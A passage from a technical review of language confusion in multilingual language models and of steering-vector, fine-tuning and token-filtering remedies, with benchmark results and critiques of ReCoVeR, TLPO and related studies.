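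The Language Confusion Benchmark of 2024 has 2,600 prompts in its monolingual part and 4,500 in its cross-lingual part. Each cross-lingual prompt has an instruction such as "Reply in Turkish" before, after or inside the task. Answers can be at most 100 tokens long.

The line-level pass rate misses a single English word in an otherwise Arabic line. Marchisio and colleagues therefore added a word-level pass rate, or WPR, which covers only the responses that have no wrong line:

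WPR = responses without a wrong line or word / responses without a wrong line

No available program could reliably identify the language of a single word, so the WPR check looks for common English words in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers. In languages with the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German answer. WPR alone also doesn't show how often a model answers in the right language. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its LPR is 1% but its WPR is 100%.

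Much of the confusion in the older Llama models seems to come from fine-tuning on English conversations. On prompts in six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B had an LPR of 98.5%, while the chat version had 6.0%. Complicated tasks also made confusion more likely. GPT-4o had a cross-lingual LPR of about 97% on two sets of simple prompts but 82.1% on a set of complex ones. Prompt length alone had no clear effect.

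Stray words have a different cause. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine places where Command R, a model from Cohere, switched from Chinese to English. At those places, the model was choosing among 3.6 candidate tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, so it was more likely to pick an unlikely English word. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and lowering it from 1 to 0 raised WPR from 86.5% to 97.2%. A developer who only needs to prevent stray words may not need a steering vector.

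### How often newer models fail

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of four small open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The target languages were Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. A response passed if it contained no word in a wrong language, which is a stricter criterion than LPR.

On average over five tests, 96.7% of responses passed when English words were allowed, and 63.3% passed when they counted as errors. Neither figure is quite right, because an answer written entirely in English passes under the first rule, and a single English abbreviation makes an answer fail under the second.

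The share of correct words helps to tell these cases apart. In the monolingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark, where models should answer in the language of the prompt, 83.5% of responses passed the strict rule and 99.7% of words were in the target language, so most of the failures must have been isolated English words. In the cross-lingual part, where the prompt asks for an answer in another language, 43.9% of responses passed and only 78.1% of words were in the target language, so the failed answers contained much longer stretches of English.

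### A vector from prompts with and without an example

An early remedy, which Yunfan and colleagues (2025) called language steering at inference, was based on the finding that an example in the prompt reduces confusion. Marchisio and colleagues had raised the cross-lingual LPR of Command R's base version from 1.1% to 95.0% with five examples. If an example helps by shifting the model's internal state, adding that shift without the example might have the same effect.

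The method has four steps, as Sterz and colleagues describe it:

1. Train a probe to identify the language from the model's states, and note which entries of the state matter most for each language.
2. Run prompts in the target language twice, once with an example and once with the instruction alone.
3. Subtract the state without the example from the state with it, set all entries that the probe did not select to zero, and average over the prompts.
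4. During generation, multiply the result by a strength and add it to the state.

Suppose the state is (6, 3, 2) with an example and (4, 1, 2.5) without one, and the probe selects the first and third entries. The difference is (2, 2, −0.5), and the mask sets its second entry to zero, which gives (2, 0, −0.5). The mask is meant to remove whatever the example changed besides the language, such as the expected format of the answer. But an entry that helps the probe identify the language may also carry other information.

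The contrast is also limited because the vector mainly counteracts English, which a model tends to fall back on without an example. If the prompt is in French and the user wants German, the model is more likely to fall back on French.

### How ReCoVeR steers

ReCoVeR, the method of Sterz and colleagues, adds the centred FLORES-200 vectors described earlier at every layer, with a separate vector for each, so each push can be small. For Llama 3.1 8B, they list an α of 0.2 when the prompt and target languages differ and 0.05 when the languages match. Over 32 layers, pushes of 0.2 add up to at most 6.4, which is close to the single push of 5 that worked well in *CLaS-Bench*. The other two models needed larger values, between 1 and 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B and between 0.5 and 2 for Gemma 2 2B. Sterz and colleagues chose these values on 600 machine-translated prompts and discarded any value that made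 the text unreadable. Restoring the state's original length after each push worked best in every setting except cross-lingual steering of Gemma.

The researchers also trained a version called ReCoVeR+, which adds a learned correction to the steered state ĥ:

h ← ĥ + BA[h, r(target), r(prompt)]

Here A compresses the current state and the two language vectors into 32 numbers, and B expands these into a correction with the same number of dimensions as the state. B starts at zero, so training begins from the fixed method. The correction depends on h, so it can differ from token to token.

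ReCoVeR+ must also work for monolingual prompts, where subtracting the prompt language's vector from the target language's would leave zero. Sterz and colleagues therefore subtract only 0.9 times the prompt language's vector. For a German answer to a German prompt, this leaves 0.1 · r(German), which gives the ordinary German direction when scaled to length 1.

The training data consisted of 4,400 pairs of prompts and answers, which GPT-4o had translated into 18 languages. In 3,637 of them, the prompt and the answer were in different languages. The prompts did not name the target language, so the model had to rely on the vectors. The training data did not include Italian, Korean, Turkish or Vietnamese, so the team could test whether the correction works in new languages.

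### Large gains when the prompt is not in English

The team used MultiQ, a set of simple questions in many languages, to measure accuracy as well as language. For the cross-lingual test, they asked the questions in seven languages other than English and added a translated instruction, such as "Answer in German!". GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it was also in the expected language. The table shows accuracy and LPR (in this study, a share of lines) in percent.

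| Model and method | Same language: LPR | Same language: accuracy | Different language: LPR | Different language: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 16.6 |
| with Yunfan's method | 95.7 | 52.8 | 33.4 | 13.8 |
| with ReCoVeR | 93.8 | 61.3 | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| with ReCoVeR+ | 95.8 | 62.1 | 91.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7 | 61.8 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| with Yunfan's method | 92.7 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 23.8 |
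| with ReCoVeR | 92.0 | 62.7 | 88.1 | 32.1 |
| with ReCoVeR+ | 93.2 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8 | 38.5 | 35.7 | 17.9 |
| with Yunfan's method | 93.5 | 34.8 | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| with ReCoVeR | 91.6 | 38.3 | 76.1 | 27.4 |
| with ReCoVeR+ | 92.9 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 29.4 |

When the prompt and target languages were the same, the models already answered in the right language more than 90% of the time, and steering made little difference to LPR. When the languages differed, ReCoVeR nearly tripled Llama's LPR.

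Models answered in the wrong language much less often when cross-lingual prompts were in English. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Llama had an LPR of 91.0% without steering and 97.9% with ReCoVeR. The gap between this benchmark and MultiQ is just as wide for well-resourced target languages, so MultiQ's low-resource targets don't explain it. When asked to answer in German, Llama scored 95.2% with English prompts and 36.7% with prompts in other languages. The two tests also used different questions and instruction wording, so the prompt language may not account for the whole gap.

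ReCoVeR's fixed vectors failed in one monolingual case where there was room to improve. Gemma often answered in English on the Language Confusion Benchmark, with an LPR of 57.5% for Chinese prompts. ReCoVeR lowered this slightly to 56.5%, while ReCoVeR+ raised it to 93.0%. A larger α might have helped ReCoVeR, since it used only 0.5 for monolingual prompts in Gemma.

Yunfan's method lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by almost 12 points for Llama on same-language questions. Sterz and colleagues suspect that changing only some entries of the state produces combinations that later layers have never received as input. This is plausible, but they did not test the same vector without the mask. They also had to set the strength themselves. Because Gemma's output collapsed, they used a strength far below Yunfan and colleagues' range for that model.

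### What the average accuracy conceals

Answers in the wrong language always counted as wrong, so accuracy could rise simply because more answers were in the right language. Dividing accuracy by LPR gives a rough estimate of how often the right-language answers were correct. For Llama, this ratio fell from about 50% without steering to 27% with ReCoVeR. The estimate is rough because Gemma's accuracy for Swahili without steering (13.6%) was higher than its LPR (10.6%), so the two measures can't have counted the same answers in the same way. The unsteered model may also have switched language mainly on easy questions. Even so, most of the newly gained right-language answers were evidently wrong.

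The average for Llama also hides large differences between target languages:

| Target | LPR: no steering | LPR: ReCoVeR | Accuracy: no steering | Accuracy: ReCoVeR | Accuracy: ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 34.9 | 53.1 |
| Chinese | 25.1 | 96.6 | 16.9 | 34.9 | 47.6 |
| French | 32.7 | 97.2 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 50.0 |
| Basque | 48.1 | 92.1 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 72.4 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 25.8 |

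Much of the gain in accuracy came from English. Without English, ReCoVeR raised Llama's average accuracy by about 5 points instead of 9. For Swahili, LPR almost doubled, but accuracy fell by 9 points. Accuracy also fell for Basque, but by less.

Llama's limited knowledge of Swahili can't fully explain the loss of accuracy with the fixed vector, because ReCoVeR+ reached an accuracy of 25.8% with a similar LPR (69.4%), although its training data contained neither Swahili nor Basque. Some of the loss may come from using one α for every target language. ReCoVeR+ may also have recovered some accuracy because it was trained on 4,400 good answers. Repeating the training without the language vectors would show how much.

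This pattern has exceptions. With ReCoVeR, Qwen and Gemma became more accurate in both Swahili and Basque. But Qwen's accuracy for Persian fell from 19.4% to 14.7% as its LPR rose from 55.9% to 97.2%, so accuracy can also fall when the target is not a low-resource language. The learned version, ReCoVeR+, does not always improve on ReCoVeR. On Gemma, it was about 11 points less accurate for Turkish and 8 points less accurate for Basque.

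One sample answer shows that steering can change content as well as language. A German prompt asked for the name of the star closest to Earth and requested the answer in French. Without steering, Llama answered in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR, it answered in awkward French that it was the Sun, which is strictly correct. This would raise an accuracy score, although the vector was not meant to change the facts in the answer.

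### Further tests of ReCoVeR

Sterz and colleagues tested whether steering affected Llama's knowledge, using German, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili and Chinese translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many school and university subjects. ReCoVeR changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of these languages. In Swahili, accuracy was 38.3% without steering and 38.6% with it. The model only had to print the letter of the right option, so the test shows that steering did not disturb the choice between options, but not whether the model could still explain a fact in Swahili.

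In a summarisation test, the team asked for Spanish summaries of English texts, French summaries of Spanish texts, Turkish summaries of French texts and Swahili summaries of Turkish texts. Llama never wrote in French for the Spanish texts without steering, and always did with ReCoVeR. For Swahili, its LPR rose from 3.0% to 85.2%. Quality is harder to judge from the reported scores because they measure word overlap with a reference summary. Llama's unsteered summaries scored 0.17 against the French references even though none were in French, compared with 0.23 after steering.

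To test which layers matter, Sterz and colleagues left out the steering at one layer of Qwen at a time. Steering all layers gave the best LPR, 90.5%, on complex prompts in six languages. LPR fell most when they omitted steering at layer 1 or 2, and it also fell more when they omitted it at one of layers 22 to 27 than at a middle layer. They connect this with the view that the middle layers work in a largely English-centred space. But when one middle layer is left unsteered, the steering at neighbouring layers still pushes in much the same way and may compensate. Omitting steering at all the middle layers together would be a more informative test.

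The researchers also removed the written instruction, so that only the vector indicated the target language. Qwen and Gemma then needed a higher steering strength (α), 2 and 4 respectively. The vector alone worked better than the instruction alone in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. The paper reports that Llama's α stayed at 1 but lists it as 0.2 in the settings, so the strength used for Llama is uncertain.

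Finally, they tried calculating a separate vector for each position in the text, which usually made results worse. Sentences vary so much in length and structure that the averages for different positions came out nearly identical.

### Reversing the language component

Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, addressed texts that drift from one language into another. Their push depends on the current state. For each pair of languages, they collect the states of all tokens in parallel sentences and calculate the mean h̄ and the first principal component v, the direction of length 1 in which the states vary most. They assume that this direction represents the language. The rule is

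p = (h − h̄) · v

h ← h + s · p · v

The number p measures how far the state lies from the mean along v, and s sets the strength. Because v has length 1, the step adds s · p to the original p, so the new value is (1 + s)p. If English states lie near p = −2 and Chinese states near p = 2, a Chinese state changes as follows:

| s | New value of p | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | removes the component |
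| −2 | −2 | reverses it, reaching the English average |
| −3 | −4 | reverses and doubles it |
| +5 | 12 | makes it six times as large |

The best values of s were mostly between −2 and −5, so the successful interventions did more than remove the language component: they pushed the state well past the midpoint, and usually past the mirror image of its original position.

The rule has no fixed target language. With s = −3, an English state at −2 would move to +4, on the Chinese side. The method therefore works only if the state is on the wrong side when the rule is applied. The gated and probe-based methods described earlier avoid this by adding little or nothing to a state that is already in the right language.

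Goncharov and colleagues steered the last two layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They took 20-word excerpts from English TED talks, had a model translate the second half of each into Chinese, Spanish, Russian or Hindi, and tried to make the steered model continue in English. They first compared its next-token probabilities with those it gave after the fully English excerpt. For Chinese in Qwen, steering reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 10.15 to 4.52. The overlap between the 50 most likely tokens in each case rose from 4% to 26%, so the predictions remained quite different from normal English ones.

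They then had Llama continue each of 500 excerpts for 100 tokens and used a code-switching index to measure how much the continuations mixed languages, where lower is better. Continuations of fully English excerpts scored 0.02. The last two columns use the values of s that worked best on next-token probabilities and on the index.

| Second language | No steering | s chosen on probabilities | s chosen on the index |
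|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The score drops sharply for every pair, but a model that repeats one English phrase also scores low. This is a concern because small changes in s could turn fluent mixed text into repetition, and strong settings made repetition more likely. Three of the four best values of s by the index were −5.0, the strongest setting in the search. For Russian and Hindi, the steered text scored lower than the continuations of normal English. Goncharov and colleagues did not measure whether the text kept its meaning.

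Unusually, the best s for English and Hindi in Qwen was +5.0, which enlarges the component instead of reversing it. Goncharov and colleagues conclude that the direction of greatest variation must have represented something other than language. This can happen because parallel text matches the content of sentences across languages but doesn't remove the differences between tokens within a sentence. For example, if two language means lie 2 apart, the gap contributes a variance of 1 along its direction. If tokens within each language have a standard deviation of 3 in some other direction, their variance there is 9, and principal component analysis ranks that direction first. The difference between the two means, by contrast, always points along the gap between the languages.

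This explanation is probable but not certain, because Goncharov and colleagues also report that the first component separated the languages almost perfectly for every pair and both models. Whatever the component represented, enlarging it did not make Qwen's predictions much more English, as the overlap in likely tokens rose only from 11.2% to 11.7%. The divergence fell from 9.60 to 7.02, perhaps because the model became less confident in its Hindi predictions without favouring English ones.

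### Fine-tuning and filtering tokens

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights permanently, whereas a developer can switch a vector off. Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R on example answers. Its monolingual LPR fell from 86.2% to 77.8% when all the examples were in English, but rose to 98.3% when 10% were in other languages. On cross-lingual prompts, both mixtures gave an LPR of about 78%, perhaps because the instructions in those prompts are always in English.

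Choo and colleagues compared four kinds of fine-tuning and measured the damage to other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. DPO and ORPO train it on pairs of answers, making the good one more likely and the bad one less likely. Their own method, TLPO, trains the model only at the first token where an answer enters the wrong language. Among the 16 most likely tokens at that point, it shifts probability from those that lead to the wrong language to those that don't. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models and four languages. Accuracy is measured on ten tests.

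| Method | Responses that pass, English allowed | Accuracy | Responses that pass, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the confusion with languages other than English but lowered accuracy by almost 8 points. TLPO removed as much and barely lowered accuracy when English words were acceptable. Training the models to avoid English altogether lowered accuracy with every method, and more than a fifth of TLPO's responses still failed. Choo and colleagues suggest that models rely on English for part of their knowledge, so suppressing English words also harms the content.

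These figures do not show whether fine-tuning is better than steering, because Choo and colleagues did not test a steering vector and their cross-lingual prompts were in English, where ReCoVeR had less room to improve results. Editing neurons can also reduce language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* compared Llama3-8B with a version tuned on several languages to find a small set of critical neurons. For many languages, editing these neurons reduced confusion as much as the multilingual tuning did.

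Two other methods change only the final choice of token, not the model's internal state. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) raise the scores of tokens in the desired language, either by a fixed amount or by one that depends on the model's confidence in that language. They report less language confusion without a loss in the quality of summaries. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) trains a small network to predict which groups of languages are acceptable at each step and blocks tokens from the others when necessary. This works because a suitable token is usually among the model's top candidates. But the gate treats all languages in the Latin script as one group, so it can keep English words out of a Korean answer but not out of a German one.

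## Whether a language vector changes more than the language

If a language vector carried only language, adding it should not affect whether a model solves a sum correctly. Several teams have added language vectors to try to improve accuracy. In most of their tests the answer is a number, a letter or a fixed label, so accuracy can't rise simply because more answers are in the right language, which partly explained the gains with ReCoVeR.

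A gain in accuracy has at least three possible explanations. The vector may carry knowledge tied to a language, so it should help most with questions about places where people speak that language. It may instead move the model's processing to a language in which the model is more competent, usually English. If so, pushing towards English should help, and pushing away from English should reduce accuracy. Or any small disturbance may help, in which case a random vector should help just as much.

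### Steering the examples in a prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Good examples are easiest to find in English, so a model may see six solved problems in English followed by a question in Swahili. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* tries to correct this mismatch with a vector that points from English to the language of the question. The vector usually works best when added only to the English examples, which it moves towards Swahili.

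The paper tested three models on two sets of mathematical word problems (MGSM and MSVAMP) and on XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The worked reasoning in the mathematical examples is always in English. The table gives average accuracy in percent without and with steering.

| Model | MGSM | MSVAMP | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
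| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.01 → 65.87 | 65.84 → 68.60 | 61.38 → 64.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.95 → 71.83 | 75.18 → 76.68 | 74.81 → 75.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 81.55 → 84.23 | 82.10 → 83.90 | 72.73 → 74.66 |

With example questions in the target language, Llama reached 68.16% on MGSM, so the vector achieved about two thirds of the gain from using such examples. When Llama translated the examples itself, it reached 66.07%, almost the same as with steering, but it had to generate 324 extra tokens per question.

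The size of the gain depends on careful tuning. For each language, the paper tried 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four choices of tokens. It chose the best one on 83 validation questions and tested it on 84 others. If no combination beat the unsteered model in validation, the paper left that language unsteered, as it did for Japanese on MGSM. With one setting for all languages, Llama's accuracy on MGSM rose by only 2 points, to 63.00%, compared with almost 5 points when each language was tuned separately. The larger gain held up when the paper repeated the experiment with different examples and vectors, averaging 5.29 points over three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.04 to 7.77.

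### How much a random vector can do

To test whether the direction matters, the paper replaced each language's vector with the vector of the nearest language in the model, the vector of the farthest language, or a random vector. Each replacement had the same length as the original and was tuned in the same way. The test covered 12 languages with 84 questions each, so the percentages for Llama on MGSM are the share of 1,008 questions answered correctly.

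| Vector added | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01 | 615 |
| The question's own language | 65.87 | 664 |
| Nearest language | 63.59 | 641 |
| Random (average of three) | 62.43 | 629 |
| Farthest language | 62.10 | 626 |

Steering with the right vector gained 49 answers, and steering with random vectors gained about 14. A random vector contains neither knowledge nor a language, so up to 30% of the gain may have nothing to do with either. Any disturbance can change borderline answers for better or worse, and tuning selects the disturbances that happen to help. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the vector's direction.

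The evidence that related languages can share a vector is weaker. The nearest language's vector beat the random ones by only 12 answers, and the individual results are erratic. Swahili rose from 55.95% to 64.29% with the vector for Catalan, an unrelated language that was nearest to it in the model. Basque fell from 32.14% to 29.76% with the vector for Swahili. Japanese did better with random vectors than with any of the language vectors in this comparison.

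On XNLI, random vectors accounted for more of the gain. They produced about two thirds of it on Llama, nearly three quarters on Qwen2.5-7B and one third on Qwen2.5-14B. These random vectors had length 1, while the language vectors kept their original length, so the comparison is less fair than the one on MGSM. But by this comparison, the language direction could explain less than one percentage point of the gain on two of the three models.

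Vectors calculated from the benchmarks' own questions worked better than vectors calculated from the general sentences in FLORES-200, so they must contain something useful besides the general difference between two languages. With the FLORES-200 vectors, Llama scored 62.00% on MGSM, slightly less than with random vectors, and 58.88% on XNLI, less than without steering. Part of what the MGSM vectors add may come from the English reasoning that both versions of each MGSM example contain. Averaging over those tokens also captures how the model represents English reasoning that follows a Swahili question.

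However, this can't be the whole explanation, because vectors from XNLI, whose examples contain no such reasoning, also helped with mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B, in the seven languages that both tests cover, XNLI vectors raised accuracy on MGSM from 73.64% to 77.04%. MGSM's own vectors raised it to 76.53%, which is three fewer correct answers out of 588. Transfer between the two mathematical tests was worse. Vectors from MGSM left average accuracy on MSVAMP unchanged at 75.18%, and vectors from MSVAMP raised accuracy on MGSM by only half a point. If the vectors carried a skill such as arithmetic, transfer between these two tests should have been the strongest.

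### Pushing the question towards English

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, steered in the opposite direction. They gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models the same multiple-choice questions in English and in another language, and recorded the state at the last token of each prompt, just before the model picks a letter. For each language and test, they computed a vector by subtracting the other language's mean state over 50 questions from the English mean. They added this vector, scaled by a steering strength γ, at the last token of new questions. A positive γ pushes the state towards English, and a negative γ pushes it further towards the question's own language.

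The team measured accuracy and two kinds of agreement. Consistency compares how a model ranks the answer options in two languages, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical. Positive transfer from English is the share of questions the model answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in the other language. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 60 of those right in Swahili, the transfer is 60/80 = 0.75. High consistency doesn't guarantee quality, because a model that repeats its English mistakes in Swahili is also consistent.

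In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy, consistency with English and transfer all rose as γ increased, with accuracy highest at a γ between 2 and 3. A negative γ lowered accuracy considerably. This is evidence that the gain depends on the direction of the steering, since steering by the same amount in opposite directions had opposite effects. Lim and colleagues did not test random vectors, so it is unknown how much of the gain an arbitrary disturbance could produce.

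Larger models gained little. Qwen 2.5 32B sometimes lost accuracy as it became more consistent with English, both on a test of world knowledge and on one that asks for the most sensible ending to a text. Lim and colleagues relate this to their logit lens results, in which the smaller models' middle layers favoured the English wording of the answers, while those of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B favoured the wording in the question's language. If a large model can directly use what it has learned in Korean, a push towards English may replace good processing with processing that is no better. Lim and colleagues also suggest two simpler reasons, that the large models had less room to improve and that adding a fixed vector may suit their internal states less well.

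If the competence explanation is right, the gains should be largest in languages where the model is weakest. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, this was true mainly of languages written in the Latin script, perhaps because the model already connects their words to English more easily.

The same gains could also come from correcting a bias in which answer letter the model picks. If a model picks option A too often when the question is in Yoruba but not when it is in English, the average difference at the last token would include a push away from A. Adding that difference would raise accuracy without moving any reasoning into English. Comparing how often the model picks each letter before and after steering would help rule this out.

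### Vectors learned by training

Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, also pushed prompts towards English, but trained the vector instead of subtracting averages. They wanted a v that satisfies

h(English) ≈ h(other language) + v

for a prompt and its translation, and they trained it in two ways. One method minimises the average squared distance between the two sides. The v that minimises this distance is the average of h(English) − h(other language), so fully trained it would equal a difference in means on the same data. Any advantage over that simpler method would have to come from the details of training, such as stopping early.

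The other method trains v on the model's responses. Adding v should make an English response more likely and a response in the other language less likely, while subtracting v should do the reverse. This vector can capture anything that makes English responses more likely, including features that have little to do with language. It was usually the better of the two methods.

The table compares steering with two baselines, no steering and translating the prompts into English with Google Translate. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and M3Exam consists of school exam questions.

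| Model and method | MGSM | XCOPA | XNLI | M3Exam | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 32.6 | 81.6 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| with learned vector | 38.6 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 49.0 |
| with translation | 37.6 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19.6 | 47.6 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| with learned vector | 22.9 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 34.4 |
| with translation | 25.0 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 41.5 |

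A language vector can change the content of an answer without changing its language, as one sample shows. In a French problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, of which she eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. Without steering, the model mentioned the muffins but did not subtract the eggs used in them, and answered $26. With steering, it subtracted both the eaten and the baked eggs and got the correct answer, $18. Both answers were in English.

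The training data may explain part of the improvement. For mathematics, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the vectors on MSVAMP, which contains the same kind of problem as MGSM. They found that steering worked best when the training and test texts were similar, much as the few-shot vectors worked better when they came from benchmark questions. They did not test random vectors either.

They tried French, Spanish and German as target languages in place of English, and describe the results as comparable. This seems right for Llama 2. Averaged over Russian, Japanese, Spanish, Chinese and German questions from MGSM, its accuracy was 19.3% without steering, 22.3% with steering towards French and 23.1% with steering towards English. On Aya, however, steering towards French gave 32.7%, the same as no steering, while steering towards English gave 38.7%. Aya's results therefore favour English in particular,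 unless the French vector was too weak to change the answers. It may have been, since the French-steered scores for individual languages are within 0.1 points of the unsteered scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used vectors trained for one language on another, in six pairings such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese. Transfer worked better the closer the two languages' representations were in the model. All the vectors harmed performance on English prompts, and the paper claims that the harm grows with a language's distance from English. Its figures for Llama 2 don't support this. The French vector lowered accuracy on English MGSM questions from 32.0% to 26.4%, while the Bengali vector lowered it only to 30.8%, although Bengali is much farther from English in the model.

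### Opposite pushes that both help

Greater competence in English could explain why smaller models improve when a vector pushes a question towards English, but not the few-shot results, where the vector pushed English examples away from English. A better explanation for those results is that the examples and the question become more alike inside the model, which is consistent with the improvement from real examples in the target language.

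But that explanation also has a problem. The few-shot paper reports a test that added the same vector to the question instead of the examples. This pushes a Swahili question further in the Swahili direction, so it becomes neither more English nor more like the English examples. Llama's accuracy on MGSM still rose from 61.01% to 63.89%, about 15 more correct answers than with the random vectors. A useful experiment would push the question towards English and leave the examples unchanged. If a mismatch between the two lowers accuracy, this should help as well.

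### Regional knowledge

Mathematics has the same answers everywhere, so it is a poor test of whether a vector carries knowledge tied to a language. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) instead used multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The questions came from SemEval, a series of competitions for language systems. The team steered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with language vectors from FLORES-200 and named the region in the prompt.

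The system answered 86.96% of the questions correctly and ranked 7th of 17 teams. The official results include no run of the same system without steering, so that score can't show whether steering helped. In later comparisons, the largest gains for single regions were about 1.5 points, average gains stayed below 0.5 points, and scores fell for some regions. Results also depended on the layer and the wording of the prompt.

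The vectors were poorly suited to distinguishing cultures. Mexico, Ecuador and Spain shared one Spanish vector, so the model could identify the country a question was about only from the prompt. For Algeria, the team used a vector for Kabyle, a Berber language that only part of the population speaks. A vector calculated from texts about each region might capture more regional knowledge, but it would no longer represent language alone.

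Al Ghussin and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same length. The effects of the random vectors stayed close to zero, while those of the language vectors varied more and included some clear losses. The team concludes that random disturbance doesn't fully explain what the language vectors do. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because each random result is an average over four vectors and each language result comes from only one. Averaging four independent results halves the standard deviation, so the random effects would look smaller even if a single random vector changed as many answers as a language vector.

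### Facts with more than one valid answer

Some factual questions, such as what citizenship a dual citizen holds, have several correct answers, and a model may choose a different one depending on the prompt language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers to such questions repeatedly and compared their distributions across languages. The answers differed most for people's occupations and least for capitals.

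Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts as it would answer German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. The vector came from pairs of English prompts, each contrasting an answer the model preferred in the target language with one it preferred in English. Because both prompts in a pair were in English, the vector is closer to a concept vector, such as one for "the answer usual in German", than to a language vector.

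The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of answers to English prompts and to prompts in the target language. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. The persona prompt told the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the matching group of speakers.

| Target | No intervention | Vector | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
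| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

The vector moved the answers in the intended direction, but the persona prompt moved them further. Steering also did more damage to answers about facts that needed no correction. One version of the Bulgarian vector made the distribution of answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, while the persona prompt changed the answers about these facts very little.

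The gap was far larger on 150 questions about customs and preferences, where the model could choose an option typical of the target culture or one typical of the English-speaking world. It chose the target culture's option on 32.7% of the questions without intervention, 33.3% with the vector (one more question) and 86.0% with the persona prompt.

Manev concludes that the inconsistency arises at least partly because the model can give the answer that is usual in German but selects another when the prompt is in English. The persona result supports this, but the test is easy because the prompt practically specifies which kind of option to choose. The vector's failure is weaker evidence about knowledge tied to a language, because Manev built the vector from a small set of facts and not from German text. A more direct test would add an ordinary German language vector to the English question about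 the person with two citizenships. If the vector carries such knowledge, the answers should move towards those the model gives in German, even though the prompt doesn't mention Germany.

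## Concept vectors tested across well-resourced languages

Manev calculated and applied the vector on English prompts, so the experiment could not show whether a concept vector works in languages other than the one it was calculated in. To test this, researchers calculate a separate vector for the same concept in each extraction language, then apply each vector to prompts in every target language.

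Five languages give 25 combinations of vector language and target language. In five of them the vector comes from the target language, and these native vectors are the standard of comparison. Suppose that without steering, 10% of a model's German continuations mention animals, compared with 30% with a German animal vector and 25% with an English one. The English vector achieves (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 75%, of the native gain. Random vectors again serve as a control.

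If the models' shared space is language-neutral, vectors from all languages should steer a given target language equally well. If the space is centred on English, English vectors should work best, even better than the target language's own. Both predictions hold only if the vectors from all languages are equally accurate.

### Topic vectors from five languages

In February 2025, Schut and colleagues applied this design to the four large models whose English routing they had measured. For each of 72 words, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences and ten prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected them. The words range from "dog" and "bank" to "thermodynamics" and "gobbledygook". Each word's vector is computed from the sentences, which contain the word. The prompts can continue with the word but don't have to. For example, "She took a" can continue with "bus" or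 "walk".

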